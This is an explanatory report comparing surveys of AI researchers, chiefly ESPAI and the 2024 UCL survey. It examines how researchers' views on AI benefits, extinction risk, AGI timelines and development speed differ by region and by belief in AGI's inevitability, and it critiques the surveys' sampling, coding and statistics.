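# How AI researchers' views on the benefits and risks of AI differ by region and by belief about AGI

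## What the surveys ask and which groups they compare

The surveys ask people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) what they expect from it, what worries them and how fast the work should go. They date back to at least 2009. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in 2024, which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues believe is the largest so far (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

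In September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that a warning from the AI company Anthropic had prompted more people to ask about "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something close to it. Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.

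Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but concede that expertise in AI may not bring any particular skill at forecasting. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods adds two reasons to ask them. A survey can refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, even if its numbers are poor forecasts. Governments also rely on some guess about the future whenever they regulate a technology or speed up its development, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may well be more accurate than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

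O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking respondents for probabilities. In their view, it treats respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the related point that experts have no track record of predicting the arrival of AGI, so it is hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. These objections apply more to forecasts than to comparisons between groups, because researchers may predict the 2040s poorly and still be the best authorities on their own opinions.

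Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while about 3% of UCL's respondents named existential risk as their main worry. The same people could have produced both figures, because one question was about how likely an outcome is and the other was about what worried respondents most. Each figure also combines answers from researchers who trained in different parts of the world and who disagree about where AI is heading, so it hides differences between them.

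### AGI, HLMI and four separate beliefs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but surveys treat the term differently. O'Donovan and colleagues left it undefined because researchers contest its meaning, so each respondent used their own definition. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and told them to think of systems that do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Software that was only as capable as a good office worker at every desk job would not meet that definition.

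ESPAI asks instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. It is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because it includes manual as well as intellectual work. It also concerns feasibility, so HLMI could exist even if hardly any employer had adopted it. Forecasts depend heavily on this kind of wording. When ESPAI asked about automating all occupations rather than all tasks, the forecast date for a 50% chance was more than sixty years later in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds.

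However AGI is defined, a person can believe that it is possible, inevitable, near, or desirable. Anyone who thinks it is inevitable or near must also think it is possible, but otherwise none of these beliefs implies another.

A researcher's beliefs about whether AGI is possible, near, inevitable and desirable can differ. For example, she might think AGI is possible and expect it within ten years if research continues as it has, but not think it inevitable, because governments could still forbid the large training runs it would need. She might hope they do, because she does not think AGI is desirable. Her colleague might think AGI is inevitable but expect it to take two centuries.

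Some survey questions distinguish these beliefs better than others. UCL asked respondents whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", without giving a date. Agreement is fairly easy to interpret, but disagreement is harder because it could come from the Paris researcher, who thinks AGI is close but avoidable, or from someone who thinks machines will never achieve it.

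In ESPAI, respondents estimate when HLMI will arrive, assuming that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. This assumption excludes some of the events that might make a person doubt that HLMI is inevitable, so predicting an early date is not the same as believing that it must come. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also distinguishes nearness from inevitability, on the grounds that the development of AGI also depends on politics and society.

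Surveys usually ask a narrower question than whether AGI is possible. Field asked whether existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked how likely it is that scaling up current approaches would do so. A respondent who doubts that current methods will lead to AGI can still expect it from a method nobody has invented yet. Field also asked whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a belief about timing with a judgement about priorities. To measure desirability, he asked separately when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible.

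### Four kinds of question about risk

Surveys ask about risk in at least four ways, and an answer to one is a poor guide to the others.

Some questions are about whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or the reverse. UCL asked this and compared the answers with those the British public gave in a survey by the Office for National Statistics. The answer is a net judgement, so it doesn't show how bad respondents think the worst case might be. Someone who expects large benefits and a small chance of disaster can sincerely answer that the benefits are greater.

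Other questions ask about priorities. UCL asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and provided a blank box for the reply. Coders sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories, assigning some replies to as many as three. Because the question asks for only one worry, a researcher who takes extinction seriously but worries more about misinformation isn't counted as worried about extinction. ESPAI instead listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved, so respondents could call all of them extremely concerning. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't show whether respondents thought a scenario deserved concern because it was likely or because it would be terrible.

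Probability questions ask how likely an outcome is, and the outcome that draws the most attention is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. In 2023, ESPAI put three versions of this question to different respondents. One asked about future AI advances in general, another asked about humans failing to control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. Another question asked all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive might, without contradiction, give extremely bad outcomes a high probability on this question and existential risk a low one on the general question.

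In the UCL results, "existential risk" is instead a category that coders applied to free-text worries about catastrophic or irreversible harm. They put worries about "alignment and control" or "disempowerment" in separate categories. Other surveys don't ask for a probability. For example, a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked whether it is plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, so people who put the chance at 2% and at 60% could both agree.

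Finally, some questions concern speed. UCL asked whether respondents agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. ESPAI asked what rate of progress over the next five years, from much slower to much faster, would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Here too, answers can depend on whether the question is about AI in general or AGI. A researcher who wants better medical imaging soon but never wants AGI could agree with UCL's statement and still choose the most cautious answer to Field's question about AGI.

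The researcher in Paris could look like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which of her survey answers a journalist picked. She could say in one survey that the benefits of today's AI outweigh its risks, and in another that misinformation is her greatest worry. She could also put the chance of extinction at 10% and want progress to slow down.

### What "region" can mean

A researcher's region can mean where they were born, studied or work. ESPAI groups respondents by where they took their undergraduate degree. In 2023, 624 people in the Asian group answered its HLMI question, along with 499 in the European group, 414 in the North American group and 72 from elsewhere. UCL asked for country of work, and 3,765 respondents named a total of 92 countries.

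AI researchers move between countries often enough that it matters how a survey assigns them to regions. Someone who was born in Nairobi, took a first degree in Beijing and now works in London would count under Asia in ESPAI, which uses undergraduate region, and under the United Kingdom in the UCL data, which uses country of work. A survey that sorted by birthplace would put her in Africa. The choice also affects what a regional difference could mean, because undergraduate region is more closely tied to upbringing and early training, while country of work is more closely tied to a person's current employer, colleagues and national debate. If one survey finds a regional gap and another does not, they may simply have sorted people differently.

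### The vocabulary of surveys

Many of the questions above use an agree-disagree scale, called a Likert scale. Respondents rate a statement by picking one of several steps, commonly five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the ESPAI paper, describes the scale as multiple choice along a single axis. Published results often merge the two agreeing steps into one figure, which hides how strongly people agree.

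Surveys usually report the median for probabilities and dates, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. If five researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean, or average, is about 17%. Extreme answers barely affect the median, which makes it stable, but two groups can also have the same median when one of them contains many more alarmed people.

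In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias in AI systems as their worry. The subgroup gap, meaning the difference between two groups' answers to the same question, is four percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. Women were also twice as likely as men to give that answer. When percentages are small, a small gap can produce a large ratio, so it helps to see both.

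No list of the world's AI researchers exists, so each survey team has to decide who counts when it chooses its sampling frame, the list from which it draws the people it invites. UCL collected the names of 165,226 people with recent papers in an online repository, including social scientists who study AI, and wrote to 99,516 of them at random. ESPAI in 2023 wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Bao and colleagues (2025), whose survey O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, drew their AI scientists from authors in a database of academic journals.

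Some surveys use sampling frames that target a different population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), includes economists and policy researchers. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the panel's organisers looked for people whom policymakers and business leaders would be inclined to consult. Interview studies look for a range of views, so they need no such frame. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on 25 interviews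 from 182 invitations, and ten of the 25 came through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations.

The response rate is the share of invited people who take part, and it depends on what counts as taking part. In the UCL survey, 7,595 people started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the people who started, while AI Impacts gives 4%, which corresponds to the people in the analysis. *Sample characteristics*, a methods page for an expert survey in five countries, describes the standard formula behind the higher figure, which counts partial answers together with complete ones. ESPAI's 15% for 2023 is the number of people who answered at least one question divided by the number of working email addresses.

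A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who do not, a problem called non-response bias. Suppose half of the researchers invited to a survey are worried about AI, and 20% of the worried and 10% of the unworried reply. The response rate is 15%, and two-thirds of the respondents are worried. The same bias can also occur within a questionnaire when people skip questions they dislike. To limit non-response bias, ESPAI's organisers paid respondents $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

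### The main surveys

Survey results can be published a year or more after the fieldwork. The UCL paper, from March 2026, reports answers from the summer of 2024, and the journal version of ESPAI's 2023 round appeared in October 2025. The table therefore shows when the fieldwork took place, where the sources state it. It also includes a Pew Research Center survey that compared the views of "AI experts" with those of the US public.

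| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Type of question | Region, AGI belief or other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | June to August 2022 | 738 | Dates and probabilities | Region of undergraduate study; date of HLMI |
| ESPAI 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2,778 | Dates, probabilities, concern, preferred speed | Region of undergraduate study; date of HLMI |
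| UCL (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June to July 2024 | 4,260 | Attitudes and free-text worries | Country of work; whether AGI is inevitable |
| AAAI members | Published 2025 | 475 | Attitudes to the field | Whether scaling up current methods leads to AGI |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 | Perceived risks and benefits | Scientists and the public |
| Pew Research Center | Published 2025 | 1,013 | Attitudes to AI's effects and regulation | Experts and the US public |
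| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | Agree-disagree statements; familiarity with safety concepts | Several beliefs about AGI |
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Repeated waves, 2025 and 2026 | Standing panel | Forecasts | AGI timelines; experts and skilled forecasters |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Published 2026 | 272 | Ranking of risks | Region of participants |

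## An attitude survey of 4,260 researchers

The UCL survey covers both region and belief about AGI. Its two main publications are *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a long report on the whole survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, and a March 2026 paper by O'Donovan and colleagues that focuses on risks and worries.

The team studies how science and society affect each other. They suspected that a few powerful people dominate the public debate about AI, and wanted to know whether ordinary researchers share those people's views. To compare researchers with the public, they reused questions from two British surveys, one by the Office for National Statistics and the other by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes.

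### Invitations and responses

The team built its sampling frame from arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They then picked about 60% of the papers' authors at random.

All of a paper's authors were eligible, not just the lead author, so the list could include the head of a laboratory, a student who helped with one experiment and a biologist who once used machine learning to sort images. But three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI, another 20% said it somewhat does, and only 32 people said it does not involve AI at all. About 71% had a PhD, and 81% were men.

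O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv over a journal database because researchers in companies and the public sector also post there. Even so, 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team sent an invitation and two reminders, offered no payment and provided the questionnaire only in English. The number of people shrank at every stage:

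| Stage | People | Share of those invited | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% | |
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% | 70% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% | 80% |

For each person in the analysis, about 22 others received an invitation and are not in it.

The last drop is surprisingly large. The team analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which would mean that 1,058 people answered the whole questionnaire but refused permission to use their answers. The survey software may have sent people who refused straight to the last page and counted them as finished. If so, the share of invited people who completed the questionnaire is closer to 4.3% than to 5.3%.

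Low response rates are common in this kind of survey. Bao and colleagues, who contacted only corresponding authors of journal articles, had a rate of 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

### The country mix

Of the 3,765 people who named their country of work, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. European Union countries accounted for 29%, and the rest of the world for roughly a quarter.

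Of the 4,260 respondents, 714 worked in low- and middle-income countries. That is 17% of all respondents, the figure O'Donovan and colleagues report, and 19% of those who named a country.

China's share is probably low partly because the team wrote to people who had published in English and asked them to answer in English, so the survey missed anyone who publishes mainly in Chinese. Counting researchers by the country where they work lowers the share further, because it leaves out those who trained in China and now work abroad.

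### Benefits, risks and speed

According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of respondents thought AI has more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two are roughly equal and 9% thought the risks are greater.

O'Donovan and colleagues merge the first two answers and report that 87% of researchers think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. This is accurate but makes researchers sound keener than they are, because more than a third of that 87% thought the two were balanced. Among the British public, 57% gave one of those two answers and 28% thought the risks were greater. The gap is large enough that it probably does not come only from differences between the samples, although one was global and the other national.

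Researchers and the public differed much more over benefits than over harms. Fewer than 1% of researchers said they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When asked to pick harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

Tech Brew reports that 29% of the researchers agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and that four in ten disagreed. Since 54% thought that AI does more good than harm, at least a quarter of all respondents must have held that view without agreeing that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

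Someone who disagrees with that statement may want a slowdown or may be happy with the current pace, so the result is hard to compare with the majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI in the newer survey Sandle describes. The UCL answers also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

A majority of respondents thought that technology companies play too big a role in setting research priorities, and two-thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects on the world. Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Among respondents who worked in companies, 43% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the original creators, slightly lower than the 47% among academics.

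### How the team coded the open question

The most quoted result comes from the question about respondents' biggest worry. They answered in their own words, so the percentages depend on how the team sorted the answers.

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then read 10% of the answers and drew up 65 codes, which the team discussed and reduced to 51 before coding the full set. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says she spent a summer reading the answers as the primary coder. She acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories, but thinks people who know the debates can notice things software would miss. The paper gives no measure of how often two coders working separately would have agreed.

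Malicious use was the most common code, appearing in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4%. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 codes.

Every worry gets a small share when respondents can name only one. For example, 77% of respondents ticked misinformation and fake news on the list of harms, but under 9% wrote about misinformation as their one worry. The 3.4% for existential risk therefore doesn't mean that most researchers are unconcerned about it.

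The boundaries between categories also affect the counts. The sample answer for existential risk is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable was counted under disempowerment (1.0%), and a worry about high-stakes decisions by AI that may not share human interests was counted under alignment and control (4.0%). ESPAI's extinction question would also have covered the disempowerment answer.

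The three categories total at most 8.4%, since some answers may have had more than one of the codes. The coders put a few more answers about powerful AI under "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "safety" (1.6%), including one in which a respondent wrote that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". A broad definition might therefore give about 10% instead of 3%. That would make existential risk and related concerns about as common as malicious use, although a similarly broad definition of malicious use would raise its share too.

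Karanam similarly says that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. She still concludes that these fears are a small part of researchers' concerns. Her conclusion holds for what researchers worry about most, since under either definition about nine in ten answers were about something else.

O'Donovan and colleagues also think the results support a hypothesis from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those slightly further away. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers' wide range of worries shows that they disagree with each other, but each might be quite certain of their own view. The public, who are further from the research, were also less positive about AI than the researchers.

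### AGI believers are keener on AI and more worried about extinction

Among respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Here, "believers" are those who agreed and "doubters" are those who disagreed.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that believers were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew reports that they were also more likely to see more benefits than risks. Only 29% of the whole sample wanted the fastest development, and even if all of them were believers, they would make up 57% of believers. So at least four in ten believers did not agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

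Yet 5% of believers named existential risk as their main worry, compared with 1% of doubters. Believers were much less likely than doubters to name hype (exaggerated claims about AI) and more likely to name privacy. The table shows these differences alongside those the team found between men and women and between sectors.

| Main worry | Group | Comparison group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
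| Hype | AGI believers: 2% | AGI doubters: 10% | 8 |
| Existential risk | AGI believers: 5% | AGI doubters: 1% | 4 |
| Privacy | AGI believers: 5% | AGI doubters: 2% | 3 |
| Bias | Women: 8% | Men: 4% | 4 |
| Hype | Works in a firm: 7% | Works elsewhere: 4% | 3 |
| Impact on jobs | Works in a firm: 9% | Works elsewhere: 7% | 2 |

The gap over hype is the largest of these, and the gap over existential risk is as large as the one between women and men on bias. Believers were about five times as likely as doubters to name existential risk, but few people in either group did. If the 3,718 people who answered the open question were split over AGI in the same proportions as the whole sample, about 95 believers and nine doubters named it.

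#### What the 5% and 1% refer to

The overall shares suggest that the 5% and 1% are for existential risk alone, although O'Donovan and colleagues label them "existential risk/alignment", which sounds like two categories added together.

Across all answers, existential risk had 3.4% and alignment and control had 4.0%, so the two together had up to 7.4%. Believers were 51% of the sample and doubters were 24%. If 5% of believers and 1% of doubters named one of the two worries, they would account for this share of all answers:

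0.51 × 5% + 0.24 × 1% ≈ 2.8%

The neutral respondents, a quarter of the sample, would have to account for the other 4.6 points. About 18% of them would need to have named one of these worries, more than three times the rate among believers. It is hard to see why people with no firm view on AGI would worry about it so much more than people who are sure it is coming.

If the figures are for existential risk alone, the neutral group has to contribute only 0.6 points, which requires a rate of about 2.4%. That is between the believers' and doubters' rates, as one would expect. Rounding could move this estimate by a point or two in either direction, but it could not make the combined reading fit the figures.

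The combined figure could be much lower than 7.4% if the coders also coded most answers about existential risk as alignment. That much overlap seems unlikely, because few answers fell into more than one of the four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use). Those categories add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers were in at least one of them. The figures could also describe alignment alone, if neutral respondents worried about it nearly as often as believers did, but this fits less well. The paper says that people who do not think AGI is inevitable mention alignment less often, but it gives no separate number.

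#### How both can be true

The group most in favour of AI is also the group most likely to name extinction as its main worry. This has at least two possible explanations, and both could be true.

The simplest explanation is that different believers gave the different answers. Believers were keener than the average respondent, so more than 29% of them wanted the fastest development, while 5% named existential risk. These could be separate people, since one group can contain both more enthusiasts and more fearful people than another. The paper does not report how those who named existential risk answered the question about speed, which would help show how much the two sets overlap.

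The same person can also hold both views consistently, because someone who expects AGI expects AI to matter more. Suppose a doubter thinks that AI will be a useful tool, with benefits worth 10 units and harms worth 4. She expects a net gain of 6 and worries mainly about something ordinary, such as misinformation. A believer thinks that AGI has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 units and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that does 200 units of harm. He expects a net gain of 70, so he is much more positive than she is, but he worries most about the disaster.

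The word "inevitable" might also matter. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, waiting delays the benefits without avoiding the danger, which is a reason to go quickly. But a believer could just as well want to go slowly so that people can prepare before AGI arrives. The team did not ask for reasons, so we cannot tell from the survey which argument believers find more convincing.

Part of the link between belief in AGI and support for fast development could also come from the format of the questions. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so they would agree both that AGI is inevitable and that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, even if the two opinions were unrelated. This tendency can't explain the differences in answers about existential risk or hype, because respondents wrote those answers themselves.

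The largest gap in the table, over hype, is the easiest to explain. Someone who thinks companies are overselling AI is likely to doubt that AGI is inevitable, since its inevitability is one of the claims that companies and commentators make. The two answers therefore partly express the same opinion.

The low figure for existential risk among doubters, about 1%, is more informative. Some doubters may think that AGI is near but avoidable, and they might be very worried about it. Either the sample contains few such people or most of them put another worry first. Field found a related pattern in his much smaller survey, where the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about was strongly correlated with other beliefs about risk.

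#### What else could explain the differences

Neither explanation accounts for the difference over privacy. There is no obvious reason why someone who thinks AGI is inevitable should be more than twice as likely to worry most about personal data. The difference is unlikely to be chance (reported p = 0.00002), so believers and doubters probably differ in some other way that affects their answers, such as their field, age or workplace.

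O'Donovan and colleagues compared two groups at a time and did not adjust for other differences between them. They say their test establishes a difference in proportions and not a cause. However, readers can use the published figures to check one alternative explanation, that believers and doubters work in different sectors.

Respondents' sector cannot explain much of the eight-point gap between doubters and believers over hype. People in firms named hype three points more often than other respondents did, so even if every doubter worked in a firm and every believer in a university, the gap would be only about three points. Sector also cannot explain the gap over existential risk, because Karanam reports that about 3% of respondents in both academia and industry named it.

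The same reasoning can't rule out country of work, because the paper contains no comparable figures for countries.

### What the survey shows about regions

The paper's one regional finding is that researchers in the UK showed "no substantial divergences" from the others on major issues. O'Donovan and colleagues checked this because they wanted to compare a worldwide sample of researchers with the British public, and the comparison would have been misleading if British researchers were unusual. They don't list the issues they checked or say how large a difference would have counted as substantial.

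The team tested whether researchers' answers to the open question differed by gender, sector, belief in AGI, optimism about AI and whether they thought the public lacks understanding. It did not test for differences by country.

The UK check is weak evidence about whether other countries differ from each other. UK researchers could match the average of everyone else even if there were large differences within that group, because those differences could cancel out. For example, if support for fast development were 10 points below average in the United States and 31 points above average in China, the two differences would almost cancel out, because the sample has about three times as many people from the United States as from China.

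O'Donovan and colleagues refer readers to *Visions, values, voices* for the full set of questions and a commentary on the answers. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation released the first version on 25 March 2025 and has since replaced it with a newer one. The first version's summary lists thirteen findings, including that researchers "do not speak with one voice" and that optimists and pessimists have different views on AI, but none compares countries or regions. Neither the summary nor the 2026 paper gives figures by country, so if the team has published any, they are in the body of the report.

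If the percentages refer to the people who named a country, the survey had about 940 respondents in the United States, 1,090 in the European Union, 410 in the UK and 300 in China. These groups are large enough that a difference of 15 or 20 points between any two of them on a question such as speed would be easy to detect. Differences in the rarer worries would be much harder to detect. At the overall rate of 3.4%, only about ten respondents in China would have named existential risk, so a handful of answers could double or halve the figure.

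The survey provides almost no information about most other countries. China and India account for 60% of the 714 respondents in low and middle-income countries, which leaves about 290 people across the other 45, or about six per country. Combining those 45 countries would give a usable sample, but the researchers in it would have little in common apart from their countries' income level.

A breakdown by country would also help interpret the results on AGI. Suppose researchers in one country are more likely to believe AGI is inevitable, and also want faster development because their government treats AI as a national priority. Believers would then seem keener on speed in the worldwide figures even if believers and doubters within each country wanted the same speed. Comparing the two groups within each of the larger countries would test this. The team asked the three questions needed: which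 country respondents work in, whether AGI is inevitable, and whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

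## Forecasting surveys compared by region

Unlike the UCL team, the ESPAI team has published regional comparisons, the newest of which come from October 2023. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else and were slightly more hopeful about its long-run effects. Yet their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar outcome was 10%, compared with 5% for North America and Europe.

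AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025. The 2023 answers are now three years old, so the regional differences may have changed.

### How ESPAI works

In 2016 and 2022, the team wrote to people who had published the year before at NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) or ICML, two of the most prestigious machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. That year, the answers of people who had published at the original two conferences were very similar to those of the full sample, so the rounds are probably still comparable.

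In 2019, another team ran a closely related survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The team wrote to authors from the same two conferences and reused several of ESPAI's questions, so the results help fill the six-year gap between ESPAI's first two rounds.

| Survey | Year of papers | Venues | Invited | Responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
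| ESPAI 2016 | 2015 | 2 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2018 | 2 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2021 | 2 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2022 | 6 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

The number invited in 2022 is an estimate based on the response rate. The team wrote to only a random half of the eligible authors that year because it shared the address list with another survey.

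In 2016 the team offered a financial reward but did not say how much, and Grace and colleagues give no separate amount for 2022. Before adopting the $50 payment in 2023, the team tested it by offering $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. Substantially more of the first group replied.

The survey software assigns many of the questions at random, so most respondents see only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, for example, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for HLMI, 774 gave them for the automation of all occupations, and 2,704 answered the question about HLMI's long-run effects. Because assignment is random, each version of a question goes to a similar mix of people from each region, so differences in wording are unlikely to produce a regional gap.

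The HLMI question has two forms. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive three dates (10, 20 and 40 years away) and give the probability that HLMI will exist by then. The two forms are logically equivalent, but people who receive dates consistently give later forecasts. In 2023 they put the 50% point 34 years away, compared with 17 years for people who received probabilities.

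The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate how likely that person thinks HLMI is by any given year. The team then averages the curves, and the group's date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2050, although only one of the three would have chosen that year.

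The type of curve the team uses always reaches 100% eventually. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. The method treats their doubt as a forecast that HLMI will take a very long time.

Zhang and colleagues also group people by the region of their first degree, as a proxy for where they come from, and cite research that found this proxy can be wrong for up to 20% of people. Such errors tend to make differences between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each of two groups belonged in the other, a true difference of 20 years between the groups' average forecasts would appear to be only 12.

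### The 2016 gap

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the first survey round, found that Asian respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while North American respondents gave it the same chance within 74 years. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents.

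In 2016, 259 people answered the HLMI question. If they had the same regional mix as the whole survey, about 80 were in the Asian group and 65 in the North American one. These groups are small, but a difference as large as the one between them would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001).

The regional gap also does not come from the Asian group being younger or less established. Grace and colleagues estimated the effect of region while holding gender, citations, years in the field and the form of the question constant. A North American respondent's forecast was about 2.9 times as far in the future as a comparable Asian respondent's, and a European's was about 1.7 times as far. Neither citations nor seniority predicted forecasts.

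The team also asked when machines would be able to do particular jobs. These answers show a much less regular pattern. The table gives each group's estimate of the number of years from 2016 until there would be a 50% chance that machines could do each job.

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
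| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |

The Asian group's dates were earlier than the North American group's in every row, but for truck drivers the difference was less than six months. That small difference makes it unlikely that Asian respondents just prefer smaller numbers, since that habit should affect every answer. Europeans expected AI research to be automated sooner than the other two groups did, but they gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons.

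Two of the Asian group's forecasts in the table contradict each other. The group expected machines to be capable of all occupations in 104 years but of AI research, which is one of those occupations, in 109. The small sample could be part of the reason. Only 97 people answered the question about all occupations, which suggests about 30 from Asia and 25 from North America. With so few people, a difference of a few years in this table means very little.

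The HLMI result rests on more answers, but parts of it are odd. The Asian group expected machines to be better than people at every task in 30 years, slightly before they could replace surgeons and more than 70 years before they could replace all workers. North Americans put the first and last of these milestones 95 years apart, so respondents in both regions thought about tasks and occupations very differently. A regional gap in HLMI dates may therefore reflect how people imagine "every task" as well as how fast they expect AI to improve.

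Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that respondents' dates for human-level AI had no significant correlation with their dates for specific achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel. Two groups could therefore differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive and still agree about what AI will achieve in the next ten years.

### The 2019 survey and the re-interviews

Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about a slightly easier milestone, human-level machine intelligence. They defined it as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 289 people whose forecasts they analysed gave this a 50% chance by 2060.

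Respondents with first degrees from Asia again gave earlier dates than those with degrees from North America. Zhang and colleagues describe the Asian forecasts as 49% shorter, but this overstates the difference. Their model predicts the logarithm of the number of years, and they seem to have read a coefficient of −0.495 directly as a percentage. The correct conversion is:

1 − e^(−0.495) ≈ 0.39

This makes the Asian forecasts about 39% shorter. A version of the model with only demographic variables has a coefficient of −0.472, which makes them 38% shorter.

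The evidence for a gap is also weaker than in 2016. The simpler model's margin of error allows for Asian forecasts anywhere from 2% to 60% shorter than North American ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested many predictors at once, so a few would be expected to look significant by chance. They report that none of their significant results would survive a standard correction for multiple tests, and they ask researchers who cite the results to mention this.

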